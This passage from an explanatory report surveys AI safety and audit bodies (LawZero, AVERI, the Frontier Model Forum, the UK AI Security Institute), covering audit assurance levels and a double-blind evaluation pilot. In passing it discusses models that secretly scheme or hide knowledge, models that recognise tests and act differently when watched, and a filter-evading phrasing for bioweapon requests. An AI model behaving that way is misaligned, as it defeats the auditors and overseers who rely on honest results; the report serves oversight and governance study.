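Bengio told Goldman that his optimism is uncommon among people who work on catastrophic AI risks. An old worry is that any capable system with a lasting goal, even accurate prediction, will seek power because power helps with almost every goal. A predictor might learn to simplify the world to make it easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training never rewards this, because the data are fixed and nothing the Predictor causes can improve its score. This removes the most obvious incentive but doesn't rule out a model that develops a goal by accident during training. There they rely on the argument that such models are rare.

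Another difficulty is that a model might know something and not reveal it, and AI safety researchers call the problem of getting that knowledge out "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps because it has to put its reasons into words, and training penalises reasons that don't support the conclusion. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a model could hold beliefs it can't express, and that the problem is not fully solved. They argue that a model that was secretly scheming would still have to get many safety predictions wrong in a coordinated way, so the argument again depends on R.

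Separating claims from facts also may not work outside science and mathematics, because nearly all the data in other areas are things people have said. The Predictor might just learn what people usually say is true. LawZero would address this by making the system estimate the truth of every recorded claim, because it expects facts to explain many separate claims more simply than imitation could. The paper treats this as an assumption that needs testing. It seems the best assumption to test first, because researchers could check it on a fairly small model, for example with popular medical beliefs that later trials disproved.

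### From a paper to a working guardrail

There is no public sign that any company has adopted Scientist AI. In July, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) described it as built to watch, judge and block "the models you're already running", which could suggest a finished product. Fortin wrote in September that LawZero hoped to eventually use it as a guardrail for other advanced models.

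LawZero's research will take longer to put into use than METR's or Apollo's did. A company could adopt METR's capability thresholds by writing a policy, and Apollo could test for scheming on models that already existed. LawZero has to train a new kind of model and show that it predicts harm well enough to supervise agents that may be more capable than it is. It also has to persuade companies to accept the delays and refused actions. Bengio has said that companies favour agents because that is where they can make "the fast buck". A guardrail might still appeal to them if it let them use agents for work that is now too risky.

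Companies that did adopt the guardrail would face the question of who sets the limit on acceptable harm, which the mathematics can't settle. If a company can raise the limit whenever the guardrail blocks something profitable, the guardrail is only a warning system that the company can ignore. LawZero could require customers to publish the limit and any changes to it as a condition of use.

LawZero would also need outsiders to check its work. Ten of the sixteen people who wrote the safety case work at LawZero, so it is in much the same position as a developer that assesses its own model. *AI Safety* recommends surrounding Scientist AI with independent verification and other controls, and an evaluator such as METR could test the Predictor once it exists. A laboratory that wants its work to be a public good would have little excuse for restricting access, unlike a company with trade secrets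 to protect.

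## AVERI: an institute that writes standards for auditors

Anyone checking a safety claim, such as one about LawZero's guardrail, would have to decide how much evidence was enough. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is trying to settle that question for the whole industry. Miles Brundage co-founded it in 2025, after seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser, and launched it on 15 January 2026. It is a US charity that describes itself as a think tank. It aims to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal" (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*), but doesn't plan to carry out most of them itself.

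### Leaving the audits to others

Brundage expects accounting firms, testing companies and startups to do most of the auditing. "We're not trying to get all the Fortune 500 companies as customers," he told Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

An organisation that both wrote audit standards and sold audits could write standards that suited its own business. It might require a test that only it knew how to run, or keep the requirements light so that more developers would buy its audits. It would also find it awkward to criticise other auditors' work, because they would be its competitors. Brundage worries about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet deadlines and make a profit, and an institute that doesn't sell audits is better placed to object to that.

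Brundage's model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that the United States set up after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. He and his colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. AVERI has no such powers, but Brundage expects it to do some of the same work through "soft pressure".

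AVERI runs a few pilot audits and builds tools for auditors, because people who write standards without applying them may ask for things that no auditor can do. One of its researchers, Sean McGregor, released BenchRisk, a method for scoring the quality of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. An auditor could apply BenchRisk to a company's internal benchmarks and vouch for their quality without publishing the questions.

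This seems a sensible compromise, but the separation is only a plan. Brundage wrote at the launch that AVERI had changed direction several times and would do so again. Other organisations have also changed quickly. Apollo, for example, went from charity to company in under three years. AVERI could strengthen its commitment by publicly promising never to charge for an audit.

### Three directors and five advisers

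AVERI's board at its launch consisted of Brundage, Max Henderson and Mike McCormick. McCormick comes from Halcyon Futures, one of AVERI's donors.

AVERI also has five advisers: Dean Ball, David Duvenaud, Gillian Hadfield, José Hernández-Orallo and Bri Treece. Brundage wrote that the advisers advise him and the other directors hold him accountable, which is legally correct. If AVERI grew too close to Google, an adviser could object or resign, while two directors could normally dismiss Brundage.

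But they would have to agree, because on a board of three he needs only one other vote. A decision about Halcyon's money is harder still, because McCormick ought to recuse himself, leaving only Brundage and Henderson to decide.

New charities commonly have three directors. AVERI could easily add two more, but it would have to recruit them from outside its present circle. AVERI's founding paper, for example, lists Treece at Fathom, which is another of the institute's donors.

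### The budget and the donors

Kahn reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, towards a goal of $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations. If all 14 worked for the full two years, the $13 million would come to about $464,000 per person per year. That is far more than METR paid any of its listed staff in 2024, but it presumably has to cover benefits, computing, legal work and travel as well as salary.

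The cost per person may be higher, because AVERI named only seven staff at its launch, including Brundage. If it averaged ten people over the two years and spent $13 million, each person-year would cost $650,000. The $7.5 million it already had would have paid for the full team of 14 for about 14 months.

AVERI doesn't take cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, but it does accept donations from their other employees, which METR refuses. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability. He may well be right about those who give, but the rule excludes people by job title even though the conflict of interest comes mostly from owning shares. An early engineer who never managed anyone could have far more to lose from a damaging audit than a recently hired vice-president.

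At the launch, no donor had supplied a majority of AVERI's money. This is weak protection against donor influence, since one donor could still have given 49%, and few charities could lose that much without dismissing staff. The named donors include Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder of AI safety, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup incubator Y Combinator. Brundage's announcement doesn't include the amount each one gave.

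AVERI also accepts API credits. Five companies had offered them by January, and MINT Research lists six: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. The objection to METR's free tokens applies here too, although AVERI probably needs fewer tokens because it mainly writes standards, and having six competing suppliers makes it easier to risk offending any one of them.

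#### The insurer's gift

One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, specialises in insurance for AI. Insurers need to know how risky a customer is before they set a price, and they could learn this from an audit. Brundage told Kahn that the company gave because it considers audits useful for checking whether its own standards are being met. The company also writes standards, then, and would gain if AVERI's resembled its own.

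AVERI's founding paper lists two of its many authors, Cristian Trout and Rajiv Dattani, at the AI Underwriting Company, which is also an AVERI donor. Dattani is the former METR executive who was on METR's board in November. In the paper, Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments buying AI require frontier developers to have explicit insurance cover for AI risks, though not every author endorsed every claim. Such a rule would create customers for the AI Underwriting Company. The paper names the two men's employer, but a reader would have to compare the author list with AVERI's donor list to notice the connection.

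An insurer is a less worrying donor than a developer. If it relies on an audit that misses a serious problem, it may have to pay the claim, so it has a reason to want accurate audits. But it also earns more by selling more policies, and strict, expensive audits could put customers off. AVERI could address most of this conflict of interest by publishing the size of the gift and repeating the disclosure wherever it makes a recommendation about insurance.

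### AI Assurance Levels: one claim, four audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit supports. The level describes the audit, not the company, so a company could do badly in a very thorough audit. Auditors would look at the whole organisation, including models that only its staff use. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

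Suppose a developer claims that a filter stops its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon.

At **AAL-1**, the auditor has limited access and relies heavily on information from the company. It might attack the filter for several days and report that the filter held, but it would have to trust the company's claim that customers get the same version. Brundage and colleagues regard this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Auditors may have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

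At **AAL-2**, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and examines the company more broadly. It could read all the internal tests of the filter and interview the people who maintain it. It might discover that the company ran six tests and published only the best one, or that staff switch the filter off for a large customer. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that AAL-2 audits would reveal negligence, selective reporting and gaps between policy and practice. The most advanced developers are supposed to reach this level soon.

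At **AAL-3**, the auditor makes still fewer assumptions. It might collect records directly from the servers that run the filter instead of accepting records the company selected. An honest mistake in the company's selection would then not affect the audit, and a dishonest company would have to tamper with the servers to deceive the auditor.

At **AAL-4**, the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter. For instance, it would have to establish that the company was not running an unfiltered model on secret computers. Kahn calls this level "treaty grade", meaning that countries could rely on it in an agreement with each other.

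The details of the last two examples are guesses, because nobody can do such audits yet. Brundage and colleagues consider both levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now, and want companies and funders to pay for research and pilots. One difficulty is the "Volkswagen problem", which Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*. Volkswagen installed software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. An AI company could deliberately do something similar. Apollo's work on models that recognise tests suggests that a model might also do it without the company's knowledge.

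An audit at any level can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A finding about the filter would lapse when the company retrained the filter.

The levels may be most useful for making vague advertising harder. A company that says it has had "an independent audit" could mean a few days of testing or months of work inside the company, and customers could tell which from a stated level. But a single number can't also show the audit's scope. METR saw a private risk report and internal data at Anthropic, access that looks more like AAL-2 than AAL-1, though it was answering a question about research speed and did not audit the company as a whole.

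### AEF-1: the minimum standard

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is a more modest document that covers the evaluations organisations already carry out. The AI Evaluator Forum released it in December 2025, around the time of the forum's public launch in San Diego. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced speakers from AVERI, METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce for the launch.

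AVERI is a founding member of the Forum, and some of its staff helped write the standard. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites George Balston of AVERI as a co-author of the standard, along with people from Transluce, METR and SecureBio.

AEF-1 bars the company under assessment from controlling the evaluator and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, but its checklist has the gaps that Bak-Coleman pointed out.

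An evaluator must have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues), so the access required depends on the question. Chatting with a model may be enough to find out whether it insults its users, but finding out whether it is hiding an ability may require training it further or looking at its internal activity.

Under this wording, a company and an evaluator can also disagree about what is sufficient. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither AEF-1 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes concretely when each kind of access is necessary. They propose three levels of access. The lowest gives an evaluator the model's answers and minimal information about the model. The middle one adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible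 next words, and substantial information. The highest adds full access to the internals, the ability to train the model further, and comprehensive information. Unlike AVERI's levels, which describe how far a reader can rely on the result, these describe what a company provides.

On publication, the Forum's later open letter on embedded evaluators would allow only temporary redactions on listed grounds.

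Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a "gold standard" detailed enough for an auditor to follow. The gold standard would specify, for example, when a company must discuss its training methods, whether those discussions should happen on its premises, and whether auditors should use company laptops. MATS lists Patricia (Trish) Paskov as AVERI's director of standards.

AVERI's decision not to sell audits could matter most here. Several of AEF-1's authors worked for evaluators that would have to comply with it, which gave them a reason to avoid rules their employers would fail. AVERI could propose a stricter rule, for example on recent employment, without losing customers. Evaluators and developers would still have to agree to adopt the rule, since neither AVERI nor the Forum can force them to.

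### The double-blind pilot with Google

A benchmark loses much of its value once a model has trained on its questions. But an evaluator who tests a private model through the company's usual interface sends the company every question. The company can promise not to keep them, but the evaluator has to trust that promise. The company could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but anyone who copied them would have the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator readable frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

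On 27 August 2026, AVERI, Google and several partners announced a test of another arrangement. They called it double-blind because it was meant to hide the questions from Google and the weights from AVERI.

Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a machine in its cloud. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. They came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. AVERI encrypted the questions, then decrypted and graded the answers. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, provided the program that coordinated the work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation of the same model with its own secret questions about harmful content in Singapore.

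#### How the secure machine works

The machine was a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the cloud provider can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. The chip derives a key from this number and uses it to sign a "fingerprint" of the running software. Anyone can compare the fingerprint with the one they expect and refuse to send data if the two differ.

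Trask and colleagues describe the general procedure roughly as follows:

1. One side starts the enclave. It can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
2. Both sides check the signed fingerprint.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions and its own code.
4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
5. The enclave runs the evaluation and releases the results to whomever the two sides have chosen.

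The fourth step is the hardest, because both sides may have trade secrets in their code. If AVERI can't read part of Google's code, that part might copy the questions and send them out. The proposed solution is to break the code down into operations too basic to be secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. A developer may black out a section only if software confirms that every operation in it is on an approved list. No operation on the list can send data over a network, so AVERI could safely approve the section without reading it.

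#### What the pilot could not guarantee

The pilot did not fully meet this design. Running Gemini with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's proprietary code remained, and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the machine's operating system exactly and confirm its fingerprint, although its source code is public and outsiders had validated the build process. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

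These gaps matter more because in the pilot Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. A cloud provider usually has no interest in the data, but Google did, and some of the code that AVERI couldn't inspect was Google's own.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote for Google in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a slightly weaker claim, that Google would probably have had to abuse its own code or verification services to see them. There is no sign that it did, and the arrangement is still much better than a promise not to keep the prompts. Running the evaluation on another company's cloud would have removed part of the problem, but Google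 would then have had to trust a competitor's machine with its model weights.

An evaluator who can't see the weights also needs a way to check that the model in the enclave is the one the public uses. Trask and colleagues don't seem to describe such a check. AVERI could ask both versions the same harmless questions and compare the answers, which would catch a crude substitution but perhaps not a subtle one.

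Trask and colleagues report that the method added less than 5% to the computation, and that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle. But the model fitted on a single graphics chip, and the partners have not yet tried the method across many chips working together, which the largest models need. The work was still a large advance on 2024, when Anthropic and the British institute tested an earlier version. According to MINT Research, that test used GPT-2, by then an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset.

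#### No published score

AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale quantitative results. Neither organisation published a safety score for Gemini. AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts API credits from companies including Google DeepMind.

The partners had other ties to each other. Half of the technical report's thirty authors were listed at Google and four at AVERI. The lead author, Andrew Trask, was listed at both Google and OpenMined. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges early funding from Google and several years of support from Coefficient Giving, which also funds AVERI. The technical report plainly sets out Google's place in the chain of trust, which is to its credit given how many of its authors were from the company being tested.

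The public therefore learned much about how to keep test questions secret but nothing about how well the model handled them. Withholding the results is easy to defend in a first trial, especially of a small model that Google had released more than a year earlier. It would be much harder to defend for a new flagship model, because the company could announce that the model had been independently evaluated without disclosing a bad result. AVERI could prevent this by insisting on the right to publish at least the overall result before its next pilot begins, and by writing the same condition into its gold standard.

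## The Frontier Model Forum: a safety body run by the companies

Google, which supplied the model for AVERI's double-blind pilot, also helps run the Frontier Model Forum, a safety organisation it founded with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in July 2023. The Forum works on some of the same problems as METR and AVERI, including how to test for dangerous abilities and how outsiders should check the results. But its members are developers, who pay for it and appoint nearly all of its board.

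### Members, board and dues

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) lists promises that leading AI companies made to the US government. One was to work through a forum or similar mechanism that could develop shared standards and pass on information about new risks, such as attempts to get round safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum gave its founders a way to keep that promise. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, bringing the membership to six.

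According to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders first defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, that definition excludes every model already on the market. The Forum now asks only that a model outperform every model widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company slightly behind the leaders can join.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* also requires an applicant to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for dealing with them, and show that its internal reviews can delay or stop a release. The applicant must support third-party evaluations and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. These requirements apply at entry, and there appears to be no public procedure for expelling a member that later stops meeting them.

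The Forum's first tax return, as summarised by Siviq, a website that republishes such filings, covers July 2023 to June 2024. Each voting member appoints one director. At the end of that period, the four company directors were Anna Makanju of OpenAI, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Nicklas Lundblad of Google DeepMind. Each worked about an hour a week for the Forum. The fifth director was Chris Meserole, the executive director, who came from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. If Amazon and Meta can also appoint one director each, developers now hold six of seven seats.

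The return lists four of the five directors as independent. On the tax form, this mainly means that a director takes no pay from the organisation and does no business with it. Meserole drew a salary, so the four independent directors were presumably the ones who worked for AI companies. Anyone who used this line to compare safety organisations would wrongly conclude that most of the Forum's board was independent of those companies.

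The founders had planned to bring in outsiders. When the Forum named Meserole in October 2023, it said it would create an advisory board "in the coming months" (Reuters, 2023). In 2024 it still promised a global advisory board with members from academia and civil society. The current version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* doesn't mention a board, and there is no public sign that one ever met. The Forum's second aim has also changed from advancing "independent research and science" to "the science", though that may be ordinary editing. The missing board is harder to dismiss, because it was the only part of the design that would have given people outside the companies a regular say.

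Dues came to $2 million in the first year, nearly all of the Forum's revenue. The return doesn't give each company's share, but members still owed $500,000 at the end of the year, which would fit four equal fees with one unpaid. The Forum spent about $1.03 million, including $202,000 on lawyers, $165,000 on advertising and $288,000 on pay for Meserole, its only paid officer. That pay covered about nine months and was more than METR paid any of its listed staff for the whole of 2024.

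A member that disliked the Forum's work could therefore threaten to withdraw perhaps a quarter of its first-year budget. The three-year commitment partly protects the Forum against a sudden exit, but the founders' three years ended in 2026.

### What the companies gain by running it

Suppose Anthropic finds a phrasing that gets requests about biological weapons past its filter and would probably work on Google's models too. Publishing it would help attackers, and METR couldn't pass it on because its agreements with each company oblige it to keep that company's secrets. Anthropic needs a private channel to its competitors, and a body those competitors control is an obvious place for one. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, concerning capabilities, and weaknesses in safeguards.

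It is hard to tell how well this works, because there seems to be no public count of the warnings members have exchanged and no documented case in which one prevented harm. Much of the detail has to stay secret, but the Forum could publish each year how many warnings members exchanged and how many led a member to change something.

The Forum had no employee other than Meserole until March 2024, so most of its early technical knowledge must have come from members' own staff. Those staff know things about testing that outsiders learn slowly. For example, the Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) warns that repeating a company's test often exposes mistakes in the original, and that small differences in wording or settings can change a model's result. It also acknowledges that safety training often changes a model only shallowly and leaves harmful abilities accessible. A company might hesitate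 to write that about its own product, so a joint statement from six of them is useful.

The evidence is weaker for another supposed advantage, that companies will quickly adopt rules they helped to write. All six Forum members were on METR's February 2025 list of companies with frontier safety policies, and the Forum's entry criteria may have encouraged Amazon and Meta to adopt theirs. But G42 and xAI were also on the list without being members, and the idea for such policies had come from METR.

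### What company control costs

The Forum is candid about safety training but names no company when it discusses it. It publishes issue briefs, technical reports, public comments and news, and none of these appears to criticise a named member. METR and Redwood staff wrote the outside account of the Hugging Face attack. This is to be expected, given how the board works. An executive director who wanted to publish a harsh report on OpenAI would need the support of a board on which OpenAI and its competitors have nearly all the votes, and each competitor would know that the next report could be about it.

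The Forum also doesn't set binding standards. It describes its guidance on outside assessments as a record of current and emerging practices "rather than prescribed standards". It has not announced any penalties for members.

Some members seem to agree that this isn't enough. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, September 2026) reported that three of the Forum's four founders intended to set up a separate body by early 2027. They modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors. FINRA can fine or expel firms, but the companies have not said what powers the new authority would have.

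李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the original report in The Information, gives more detail. The founders had wanted a body with government involvement, but the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves first. Meta, which belongs to the Forum, was not expected to be in the first round of assessments. The planners were considering Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano, among others, for scientific adviser, but had not yet approached everyone on their list. If Barnes took the post, METR would have another personal tie to companies it assesses.

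One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that the new authority would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation. The Forum's history gives some support to this view, since three years after promising shared standards, its leading members were planning a new body to write them.

### Outside assessment "where appropriate"

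The Forum's 2025 report shows how the idea of third-party assessment changes when the companies describing it are the ones it would constrain. The Forum gives these assessments three purposes.

**Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. If a company's tests suggest that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, an assessor might rerun the tests, check whether the questions cover the laboratory steps that stop most people, or consider whether the results justify the company's conclusion. Each method misses something. A reviewer who only studies a test's design won't notice mistakes in how it was run, and one who only reads the safety argument learns how the safeguards are meant to work, but not whether they work that way.

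**Robustness** means testing the same claim by different methods. The Forum cites METR's tests of autonomous research and Apollo's tests for scheming as examples. Robustness also includes adversarial testing, in which experts try to break the safeguards as an attacker would.

**Supplementation** means lending the developer skills or staff it lacks. A virologist might help a company design a test that its own employees will use.

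Only confirmation and robustness assessments check a company's claims. The virologist may do excellent work, but is helping to produce the company's evidence, so calling that work third-party assessment stretches the term. The Forum also stretches it by letting a company's own employees take part in open-ended robustness tests, provided they are "sufficiently independent" of the team that ran the original tests. A separate internal team can catch mistakes, but its members have the same employer and often own the same shares, so the public has no more reason to trust them than to trust the first team.

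The developer decides when an outside assessment is appropriate. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A limited check may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, while one close to it may need more. This is a sensible way to use scarce expert time, but it is circular, because the company's own tests determine how close the model is to the threshold. A company whose tests were too easy would need outside checking the most, but would conclude that it needed little.

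The Forum and outside evaluators differ on how much access assessors should have. The Forum would give them "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model weights. AEF-1, the evaluators' minimum standard, requires enough access to answer the question being evaluated. People disagree about what is necessary, so standards that are the same in theory can differ in practice, and the Forum's wording favours withholding a document in doubtful cases. The two positions conflict directly over training data, which Apollo wants to inspect.

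The differences on independence and publication are larger. The Forum lists independent judgement among the marks of a good assessment, but its main principles are rigour, expertise, appropriate access and security. It places the security duties on the assessor without setting out matching duties for the company, such as a promise not to drop an assessor over a bad result, and it doesn't give the assessor a right to publish. It wants recommendations that "can meaningfully inform developer decision-making", which treats the developer as the main reader, while the signatories of the evaluators' open letter were also thinking of the public.

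Timing explains some of this. The Forum published its report in August 2025, four months before AEF-1 and more than a year before the open letter. Anthropic and OpenAI's agreements with METR and Apollo have since gone further than the report suggests. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also signed a White House plan in September 2026 that included independent audits. The companies could take these steps without the Forum first changing its guidance. Its reports seem to record what most members can accept at the time, and individual companies go further after an incident or under government pressure.

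### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's members also fund outside research. In October 2023 the four founders and several philanthropic partners committed more than $10 million to an AI Safety Fund, which The Decoder described as support for independent researchers around the world. The money was meant for developing better ways to test the most capable models. The total was smaller than METR's 2024 revenue.

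Geeky Gadgets named the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Packard Foundation among the partners. The others were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. Some of the fund's philanthropic money therefore also came from people with ties to its corporate donors. There appears to be no public breakdown of how much each contributor gave.

At first the Meridian Institute, a non-profit that specialises in bringing opposing groups together, administered the fund with help from an advisory committee, so the Forum's first tax return shows no grants paid. This kept the companies at some distance from the grants, though the committee was to include experts from AI companies as well as independent ones. Calls for proposals have covered biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents, which closely match the subjects of the Forum's own working groups.

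Meridian then closed, and the Forum took over the fund in 2025. The Forum now lists the fund as one of its initiatives, alongside information sharing.

A separate administrator can prevent a company from vetoing a particular researcher. This matters because a scientist who wants to show that a popular safety test is useless should not have to ask the test's owner for money. But an administrator can't make companies renew their contributions, and if the companies choose the subjects, it can only fund people who want to work on them. For example, a fund could support excellent research on biological weapons for years without ever paying anyone to study whether its donors were building AI too quickly.

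There is no public evidence that a company has interfered with a grant. But a researcher who embarrasses a member company may have to apply for their next grant to an organisation whose board that company helps to appoint. Researchers may therefore choose safer topics, even if the organisation would treat them fairly.

The change of administrator also shows that the fund's earlier distance from the companies depended on an arrangement that could end. The companies could have made that distance more durable by giving the money outright to a foundation that had a board they couldn't appoint, the right to choose its own subjects, and enough capital to last a decade. A pooled fund that paid for assessments of the companies would need at least that much protection, because its grantees' findings could delay a product.

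## The UK AI Security Institute: a safety body inside government

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so the AI companies whose models it tests have no say in who runs it. By contrast, people from those companies hold nearly all the seats on the Frontier Model Forum's board. The institute is much less independent of ministers than it is of the companies.

The institute began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team working on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. That November, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the summit, according to the UK government's official biography of Nate Burnikell, one of the institute's directors. In February 2025, after a change of government, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute.

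The institute is a research organisation, not a regulator. It has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026), and it cannot fine a developer or stop a release. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), but the institute had no way to enforce this.

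### Who runs it

Until July 2026 the institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, then split that department's work among several other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the public sector to use AI moved there too.

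The people who test AI models therefore share a ministry with the people who want officials to use them. If the institute found a serious flaw in a model that thousands of civil servants relied on, the same ministry would have to decide how prominently to disclose it. The reorganisation probably didn't create this tension, since the three responsibilities moved together.

The institute has had three directors. The first, Oliver Ilott, left for a more senior post in the old department, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director. In August 2026 Henry de Zoete became director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer, as UKTN reported in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

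De Zoete had helped to set up the institute as the prime minister's AI adviser, a post that ended in July 2024, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, adds that de Zoete had earlier advised a Conservative education secretary and run Vote Leave's digital campaign. A Labour government made the appointment, so party loyalty doesn't seem to have decided it. But the same government had hired de Zoete in March as a part-time adviser on AI and investment, and that previous job may make it awkward for de Zoete to publish bad news about a large investor.

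Jade Leung combined the two sides of government policy even more directly, as both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. When Leung gave up both full-time posts in September 2026, Narayan praised Leung's work in building the institute and setting up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants companies to build data centres. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced Leung's new roles as vice-chair of the institute and adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, along with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. An institute whose technical head also advises the prime minister can get a warning heard quickly, but it may also adopt the prime minister's other priorities.

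The institute lists the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair and has an advisory board of national security and machine-learning experts, including Yoshua Bengio of LawZero. Neither the chair nor the advisers have the power over the director that a charity's board would have.

### Public money, scarce staff

The UK AI Security Institute reports having more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year, roughly ten times what METR spent in 2024. It also has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion, and it funds other organisations, including METR. Its budget doesn't depend on AI companies' share prices, as donations to some safety charities do. The government describes the funding as long-term, though a later government could cut it.

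The institute pays less than the private sector, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and like METR it can't offer shares. It has still recruited senior people from the companies it tests. Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute describes itself as "like a startup in the government". It is also one of the few places where people can work on unreleased models without joining a developer.

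Former company staff may still own shares in a developer or hope to return to one. Britain's general civil service rules cover outside interests, and officials who leave may need approval for a new job or have to wait before starting it. The institute does not appear to have published its own policy on these ties. One would be useful because the general rules were not written for a small field where a tester's next employer may well be the company under test. Readers would want to know whether testers may hold shares in a developer, and how soon someone who has led a test of OpenAI's model may join the company.

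The institute also takes company money. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI act as intended, and Microsoft pledged an undisclosed amount, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. These and other contributions gave the project over £27 million. METR would refuse such a gift, and Apollo's rules also bar grants from organisations it evaluates. If the institute passes all the money on to outside researchers, its testers' salaries don't depend on OpenAI, though its managers would presumably still like OpenAI to give again.

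### Testing by agreement

Developers give the institute their models before release voluntarily. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the change of name, staff explained what they need for a good test:

- a version of the model without safety training
- the ability to switch safeguards on and off
- permission to train the model further
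- regular discussions with the company's own testers
- a promise that the company won't record the test questions

The institute's staff prepare as much as possible before the model arrives. They design the experiments, have colleagues review them and draft the report, leaving gaps for the results. This saves time and makes it harder to quietly drop a test with an awkward result.

The institute then works through up to three tiers of testing, moving to the next when it finds something surprising or worrying:

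| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Light** | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| **Standard** | Tests adapted to the model, new attacks on its safeguards and some work by experts | One to two weeks |
| **Elevated** | Extensive work by experts, sometimes with trials of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

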